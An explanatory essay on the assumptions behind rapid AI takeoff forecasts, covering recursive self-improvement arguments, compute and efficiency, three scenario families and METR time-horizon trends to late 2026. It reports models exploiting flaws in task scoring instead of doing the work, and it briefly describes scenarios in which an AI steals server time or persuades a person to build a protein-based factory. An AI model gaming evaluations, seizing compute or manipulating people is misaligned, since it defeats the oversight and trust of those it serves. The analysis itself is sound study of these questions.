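# The Chain of Assumptions Behind Rapid AI Takeoff Scenarios

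## Rapid takeoff and the assumptions it rests on

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human experts to systems far beyond them. A takeoff is rapid if years of progress happen in months. Forecasts of rapid takeoff go back at least to 1959. They depend on several assumptions all being true, and people who reject these forecasts often reject different assumptions.

Takeoff concerns what AI systems can do, while transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Either can happen without the other. A laboratory could hold a vastly superhuman system that hardly anyone outside uses, and much more ordinary systems could remake an economy over several decades without a takeoff. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report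 that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes between capability, deployment and societal transformation. A survey of AI researchers cited in the report shows how much forecasts depend on the choice of target. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less, which is close to rapid takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a mathematical limit that no physical process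 could reach. Most of that paper is about self-sustaining acceleration, a milder case in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software. It is not sufficient, because progress can speed up on its own and still take decades to speed up much.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

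Compute means either computing work, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the chips that do it. A laboratory uses compute to produce final models (training compute), test research ideas (experimental compute), and run finished models for customers or its own research (inference compute). All three use the same chips, so while a chip is running an automated researcher, it can't test that researcher's ideas.

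Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. One measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold by this measure.

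Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. After its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency, it trains the next model on twice as many chips for the same length of time. The new run uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the laboratory would have needed 6 × 10²⁶ to match it with the old methods, so effective compute has risen sixfold. Only the doubling of training compute required more chips, and much of the dispute over rapid takeoff is about how far and how fast efficiency can rise while the number of chips stays fixed.

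*A* measures only training. Chan and colleagues point out that reducing the compute needed for inference lets a laboratory run more copies of the same system, while reducing the compute needed for training lets it train a better system on the chips it has. Nobody has a settled way to convert one kind of gain into the other.

### Good's argument and what it leaves unsaid

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion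 that leaves human intelligence far behind. A shorter version of the argument appears in his earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959).

The argument is hard to fault up to the word "unquestionably". A machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, but it does not follow that the improvements will continue, that each will be large, or that they will come quickly.

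Three of the premises missing from Good's famous paragraph (no low ceiling, a bearable cost, and better hardware as well as better design) had already appeared in his earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In it, he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine and ask it to design a successor that was larger and far more economical. He guessed 1978 for the date. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling somewhere short of gifted humans, but bet against it. He estimated the cost from the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, with perhaps a hundred dendrites each, then wondered whether his estimate was too high, since electronic components would run about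 a million times as fast as neurons. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

Good's argument depends on an unstated quantitative premise about how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom he quotes, described the favourable case as a "proportionality thesis", on which designers who are ten per cent more intelligent can produce systems that are ten per cent more intelligent too. In Yudkowsky's unfavourable case, each linear step in performance requires exponentially more work, so an amount of work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain produces log(*w* + log(*w*)).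 With natural logarithms and *w* = 1,000, the first round gives 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third is the same as the second to three decimal places. A machine that is ultraintelligent by Good's definition could therefore keep working on its own design with almost no further improvement.

Even if the returns on self-improvement are favourable, the speed of takeoff also depends on the delays between improvements. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons was released after a delay, which slowed the reaction, but without them it would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same multiplier on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth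 of a second. For AI, the corresponding delays are the time needed for training runs, experiments and building chip factories.

Cunningham and colleagues reply directly to Good's sentence, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways of making "better machines". Capability gains let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency gains get more research out of each unit of compute on tasks that AI already does. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute and human labour needs both to improve fast enough, and extra improvement in one cannot make up for too little in the other. Good had asked for both kinds of improvement in 1962, when he called for a machine that was larger and more economical.

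### The 2021 map

Martin and Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a group project to model disputes about AI risk, is an earlier attempt to separate these questions. It starts from high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do. It then asks whether a feedback loop will drive capabilities up almost vertically over a large range, whether there will be a sudden jump around the human level even without such a loop, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether many projects or only a few will have comparable systems.

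People who agree on one of these questions can disagree on the others. In Martin and Eth's reading, Yudkowsky expects both the loop and the jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects the loop without the jump, with the economy going through doublings of about a year along the way. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still has the economy doubling every few weeks or months. A sceptic also expects neither, but expects the economy to take years or longer to double. Hanson's position shows that a person can deny the intelligence explosion and still forecast a change far faster than anything in economic history.

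Martin and Eth set three conditions for a loop that runs through software. Further gains in intelligence must not become steeply harder, no limit can lie just above the human level, and intelligence, rather than some physical process, must be what holds back further progress. They say the last condition needs more internal detail and that people disagree about it. It covers compute for experiments, chip supply and training time. They also acknowledge that their map simplifies by putting intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on a single scale. Splitting the last condition into parts and adding funding gives seven questions.

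1. Can the capabilities exist? A takeoff needs room well above the human level. If machines can get no further than a good human expert, there is nothing to take off to.
2. Can developers reach them within a few years? Speed and date are separate matters. A takeoff could last three months and begin in 2070.
3. Do algorithms or scale drive progress? If researchers find efficiency gains only because their training runs keep growing, the gains will dry up when the chips stop multiplying.
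4. Can automated research accelerate on fixed hardware? Easy ideas run out. Each improvement has to add more to the automated workforce than the next improvement adds to the difficulty.
5. Do experiments need more compute than a laboratory has? If a test is informative only near the size of the largest models, a million extra researchers will queue for the same chips.
6. Can hardware expand fast? Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and AI would have to shorten that time a good deal. A hardware overhang, meaning a stock of existing chips large enough to run many copies of the right software at once, would postpone the problem.
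7. What does the compute cost? A system that matches a human researcher but costs more to run than the researcher's salary does little to enlarge the workforce.

### Three families of scenario

A rapid takeoff scenario needs favourable answers to only some of the seven questions. Which questions matter depends on the scenario, and most scenarios fall into one of three groups.

In the low-compute family of scenarios, someone finds a new algorithm that reaches and passes human ability on hardware that is already easy to get. Yudkowsky described a version in 2013 in which the first system with sustained returns on reinvestment rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on servers, and improves enormously "without the need to build new chip factories first". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a more recent version. Martin and Eth describe two ways the leap could happen. Either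 very few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one covers much of the distance, or the last piece is a "missing gear" without which the rest of the system does little. They think a computer emulation of a whole brain is a likely example of a missing gear, because 99 per cent of the work presumably yields far less than 99 per cent of the ability. They tentatively define "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, compared with three paradigms and perhaps thirty breakthroughs in the history of AI.

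In the laboratory family of scenarios, AI systems take over more and more of the research inside a large AI company and produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. This requires no single great discovery. If it greatly accelerates progress on a fixed stock of hardware, it is a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this route because a laboratory can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better hardware is delayed by manufacturing and construction. Assuming expert-level systems that cost about as much to run as today's, they estimate that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in 2025.

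In the hardware-loop family, the feedback runs through chips and the wider economy. AI systems design better chips and help make more of them, the extra chips run more AI systems, and the income pays for more factories, power and data. Martin and Eth note that total AI capability could explode this way even if no single system became more capable on a given amount of hardware. This requires that chip improvements keep pace with the number of AI chip researchers, do not become steeply harder to make, and remain far from their limits. Martin and Eth also raise a mixed case in which the software and hardware loops would each die out alone but take off together.

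| Assumption | Low-compute | Laboratory | Hardware loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities far above human level can exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for AI systems taken together |
| Developers can reach them within a few years | Only for a near date | Only for a near date | Only for a near date |
| Better algorithms can carry progress | Yes, in one or a few large steps | Yes, in a steady stream | Helps, but more chips can carry part of the load |
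| Automated research accelerates on fixed hardware | Only for growth after the first leap | Yes | No, if the combined loop is strong enough |
| Experiments fit within a laboratory's compute | Yes, and small ones must suffice | Yes | Less pressing as chips multiply |
| Hardware expands fast | No | No | Yes |
| Compute comes at a bearable cost | Yes, but by hypothesis the bill is small | Yes, above all for running AI researchers | Yes, including factories and power |

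The number of "no" entries in the table is a poor guide to a scenario's plausibility, even though each one means one less thing has to be true. The low-compute family avoids the hardware constraint by assuming an algorithm that nobody is known to have, while the laboratory family faces more of the constraints but starts from work that AI companies are already doing.

Fast change could also come without any of the three. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if there is no software feedback loop, compute stops growing in the near term, and algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly. That would be transformative AI by any definition, and the forecast would hold even if the answers to the fourth and sixth questions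 were "no".

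## Whether the capabilities can exist

Forecasters who assume AI can exceed the human level may mean that it could match the best human researchers, that it could far surpass them, or that it could far surpass them and then quickly produce powerful technologies. The usual example of such a technology is machinery that builds objects atom by atom. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and has less evidence to support it.

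If machines could match people but never surpass them, the low-compute and laboratory scenarios would both end with a large population of artificial experts, which might still transform the economy. The hardware loop can work with human-level systems if there are very many of them. A takeoff doesn't require fast new physical technology, but scenarios in which one system overpowers the rest of the world within weeks usually do, because software with no factories or armies needs a way to gain physical power.

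### The brain as an existence proof

The best evidence that machines could match human researchers is the human brain, a physical object that weighs about a kilogram and a half, runs on roughly 20 watts, and evolved without any planning. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), put the argument in three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and the emulation would be an AI.

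Critics can argue that the brain does something no computer can copy. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. Critics can also accept the whole argument but reply that matching the brain could take centuries. The existence proof doesn't establish when that could happen or how much it would cost, and it applies only to human-level capabilities.

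### Chalmers's route beyond the human level

Chalmers called a system more intelligent than any human "AI+", and a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse "AI++". His argument for AI+ relies on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. He argued that if people build AI by such a method, they will soon be able to extend it, which will produce AI+. Having children is a way of making intelligent systems, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent people. Faithfully emulating one person's brain has the same drawback, since the emulation would be about as intelligent as that person, though it might run faster.

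This premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. Developers make today's models by training large neural networks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and that performance has often improved along predictable curves. If a developer reached the human level this way, the obvious next step would be to try training with more compute. However, the premise covers only one step above the human level.

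Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can build proportionally more intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the twenty-fifth generation is about eleven times as good as the starting point. Small departures from proportionality make a large difference. If each generation's gain is instead nine-tenths of the previous gain (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), the series levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level.

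His evidence for the thesis was Alan Turing. He wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability among humans, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to have determined whether they designed a computer or nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These replies succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis a conjecture with almost no evidence.

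### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says his reasons do not show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. The reasons are mostly about growth, so only those that imply a limit on intelligence bear on whether such capabilities can exist.

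He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that sustained exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. That is fair against the hypothesis he is attacking, in which growth continues until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. It has less force against a takeoff in which ten years of progress happen in one.

Good ideas also get harder to find, which Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. A billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The chip industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Genewein and colleagues accept the chip figure but argue that the industry made up for the decline by hiring, and that artificial researchers can be added much faster. They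 estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run eighteen times as many of them at the same cost after a little over a year. They say this calculation covers only the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

The third objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be a rapid takeoff if it lasted. The fourth objection concerns physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, denser chips overheat, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must stop eventually, but none of these limits implies that it will stop near the human level.

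The last objection is harder to assess, because it depends on how one measures intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. For chess and Go, "linear" is misleading. The survey used Elo ratings, and a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Nobody has a unit of general intelligence that would settle which scale to use. This weakens both Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because both require such a unit.

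### Chimpanzees, humans and efficient brains

Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to avoid the problem of units. A human brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of much the same tissue, yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change in the brain could make that much difference once, perhaps another could too.

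One reply from sceptics is that culture explains most of the difference between humans and apes. Language allowed knowledge to build up across generations, and a human who grew up without any of that knowledge would not do much better than an ape. On this view, humans crossed a threshold that a species can cross only once, and AI systems start beyond it because they learn from human text. But human powers also jumped with farming and again with industry, without brains getting bigger. Language is also a slow and lossy way to share knowledge, whereas AI systems can copy their memories exactly, start and stop copies of themselves, and pool what each copy has learned. If culture explains human success, this is a reason to expect more from AI. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole organisations of AI systems.

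The other reply is that evolution has already made brains close to efficient. Yudkowsky has claimed instead that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Critics assume that the brain carries out 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on about 10 of its 20 watts. Each operation would then use 10⁻¹³ joules, or some 600,000 electronvolts, and dividing that by half a million would leave little more than one electronvolt. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 0.02 electronvolts, but a synaptic operation involves many bits, and erasing bits reliably takes far more energy than the minimum. An ordinary computer probably could not perform the operation with one electronvolt. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, might, but such machines exist only as early prototypes.

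The brain's efficiency does not put a ceiling on intelligence, though the critics may well be right about energy. The birth canal limits a brain's size and food limits its power, whereas a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. The efficiency argument does weaken the low-compute family of scenarios, which needs an enormous gain on existing hardware. Even there it is incomplete, because it addresses the energy used per operation and not how much thinking a system gets out of each operation. People whose brains have nearly the same size and power consumption differ enormously in what they contribute to science, though education and years of concentrated work explain part of that.

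### The argument from computational complexity

In his essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work to design, and a human team of intelligence 1 can do one unit, then a machine of intelligence 2 can do two. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, which is only about 70 per cent of the machine's own level. Naam concluded that this would not produce runaway self-improvement.

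The example has a flaw. On the same scale, the human team could only have designed a mind of intelligence 1, so it could never have built the machine of intelligence 2. A follow-up post by Naam starts instead from designers of intelligence 1 who can build a mind of intelligence 2. On the simplest reading, with quadratic difficulty, that mind can build one of 2.83, which can build one of 3.36, then 3.67, and the series approaches 4. Each machine is now more intelligent than its maker, but the gains still shrink towards zero.

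In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam that a machine can copy itself, so it never has to produce a successor that is only 70 per cent as good. Branwen also argues that the series levels off only because Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. With ten times as much work in each generation, the limit in the example rises from 4 to 40. This is a good answer for scenarios in which AI can get more hardware, but it is much weaker for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, where the extra work has to come from better software.

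Gwern also reconstructs the general argument behind Naam's example. Intelligent agents face problems whose difficulty explodes with size, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, and these never amount to much. He rejects nearly every step:

- The famous difficulty results concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, although finding the shortest route is a textbook example of an intractable problem.
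- Two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ a thousandfold in speed.
- Small advantages can decide a contest. The 2016 chess program Komodo, rated 3358, would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, and would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

He finds the same pattern in animals. A mouse has 71 million neurons and a cat has 760 million, but cats are not obviously eleven times as good at anything. The return on each extra neuron seems to have kept falling as neuron counts rose, yet humans, with 86 billion, still remade the planet.

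Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory proves AI must stay weak, but it does not show that greater intelligence requires little extra computation. Showing that would require measurements of how much capability each extra unit of computation adds, which complexity theory does not provide.

### Mathematics in 2026

The boldest current claims of superhuman research come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an unreleased internal system, that such a flow can break down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI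 Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. It added that the proof, if it survives further scrutiny, is by far the most important one an AI model has found. A Lean check leaves little room for a mistake inside the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. Days after the announcement, International Business Times reported that no one had independently verified the proof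 and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The lack of a prize is weak evidence either way, because the institute's rules require publication and a two-year wait.

It is less clear how independently the system found the proof. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern different equations, and OpenAI acknowledges their priority on it. Even so, a rumour that a related problem has been solved is useful to anyone deciding which problem to assign to 10,000 agents.

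Genewein and colleagues list other recent results, including hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how quickly certain logic problems must get harder as they grow. A correct refutation would weaken one of the assumptions behind the complexity argument, but these remain candidates until other people have checked the proofs.

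If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI systems working together have done something in mathematics that no human team had managed. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. Such a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem, and must do so on virtually every kind of task. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the answers. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI improvement may stall wherever nobody has a fast and reliable way to grade work above the human level.

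They also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed. They suggest that a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to derive general relativity. If they are right, individual systems might stay near the human level, with AI exceeding people only in speed, memory and numbers. The Navier–Stokes proof does not settle whether this barrier exists, since people had supplied both the equations and the question.

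### From intelligence to new physical technology

Engineers, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for things to grow, cool or react. This is the main difficulty for the claim that a very capable AI would soon have powerful new technologies. Yudkowsky has sketched a fast route to atom-by-atom manufacturing, in which an AI designs a set of proteins and persuades someone to mix them in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds better machinery. For this to work quickly, the AI has to predict the proteins' behavior accurately enough to succeed in very few attempts.

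Some things are hard to predict no matter how intelligent the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends a forecast by less than a week, and a million times more precisely by about 40 days. Genewein and colleagues argue that nobody can simulate the weather, living organisms, economies or societies precisely enough to skip the real experiment. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by choosing to build things that are easier to predict. Gwern quotes a saying attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A rigid, orderly molecular machine might be far easier to predict than a living cell, but the first tools for making it would probably have to come from chemistry or biology.

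Slow experiments could also delay new technology. Suppose a project takes 100 rounds of design and testing, each with one day of thinking and six days of preparing and testing samples, for a total of 700 days. Infinitely fast thinking would cut that to 600 days. If the designs were also good enough that ten rounds sufficed, the project would take 60 days. Running tests in parallel would save time too. So how quickly a new technology can be developed depends much less on how fast an AI thinks than on how far good predictions can replace trial and error.

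Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem too hard for quick progress. The AI system AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of most proteins well without solving the underlying physics. But it learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over about half a century, and no such collection exists for machines unlike anything in nature.

Known physical limits don't rule out atom-by-atom manufacturing, but Genewein and colleagues say we can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular technology is possible. They add that even a system far more intelligent than humans might not be able to rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Some sceptics go further, arguing that living cells are already close to the best possible machines of this kind, so any machines an AI made from similar parts would be about as slow as biology.

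If new physical technology cannot be developed quickly, a single system is much less likely to overpower the world within weeks, and the hardware loop is limited by the speed of manufacturing and construction. The laboratory family of scenarios is much less affected, because AI systems could still get far ahead of human researchers in software and mathematics even if their effects on the physical world came years later.

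## Whether they can be reached within a few years

A takeoff could be physically possible and still be fifty years away. Forecasts that place it in this decade mostly come from extending a trend. If developers instead need several decades, each of the three families of scenario could still happen later, but any version with a near date, such as *AI 2027*, would be wrong.

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure of capability, fits a growth rate to its past values, and extends that growth to a chosen threshold. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works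 on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### When a month of work comes within reach

Suppose the threshold is one working month, or about 167 hours, which would cover a small research project. A reasonable starting point is 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), so the wait is about 3.4 times the doubling time.

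The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models released since 2024 and about seven months for those released since 2019. Many forecasters use about four months.

An agent that fails half the time needs a lot of checking, so a forecaster may prefer the 80% horizon to the 50% one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 80% success takes two more doublings.

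| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success, from 16 hours | Month-long tasks at 80% success, from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |

All six dates fall before the end of the decade. The choice of growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away. Starting from the same 16 hours, AI systems would reach tasks that take ten working years after two and a half years at the fastest rate and six years at the slowest.

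Chan and colleagues similarly extend a doubling time of about three months and conclude that AI systems will complete tasks several months long by mid-2028, which would cover many AI research projects. "Several months" is cautious, because an 89-day doubling time would turn 16 hours in May 2026 into more than three years of work by mid-2028, and even a four-month doubling time would give about eight months.

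### How well anyone knows the starting point

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

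where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 4 hours, *k* is 1. On that curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

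A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same agent again would therefore help little with many of the tasks it fails.

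The curve is least certain for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. To locate a model's horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few remain. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, a wider gap than the one between 16 hours and a working month. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

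Cheating makes the problem worse. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

- If they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR left them out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
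- If they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours.

Depending on how cheating is counted, the model's time horizon was either almost four doublings short of a working month or already past it. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for forecasting useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a forged result. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so the 11-hour figure this rule produces could be too low.

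### How steady the growth has been

METR's estimate of the growth rate depends on which tasks it uses. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new set. It fell partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

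For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so past data cannot show where the growth will level off. Growth could speed up if AI systems help with research, or slow down if compute grows more slowly.

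So far, people who extended these trends have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. A separate forecast covered questions that models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that horizons on such questions could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model came close to exhausting that set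 of tasks too.

METR's November 2026 measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used an updated task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach a working month after a little over two doublings, around April 2027, which is close to the fastest row of the table. These are press figures without error margins, but they rule out one explanation for the earlier results, that the trend was an illusion caused by tasks that had become too easy.

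### Tasks that a computer can score

The more serious doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks predict anything about research. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that they predict almost nothing. He complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents and rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and a mistake seldom has serious consequences.

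METR accepts much of this. Its contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire rather than by someone who knows the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

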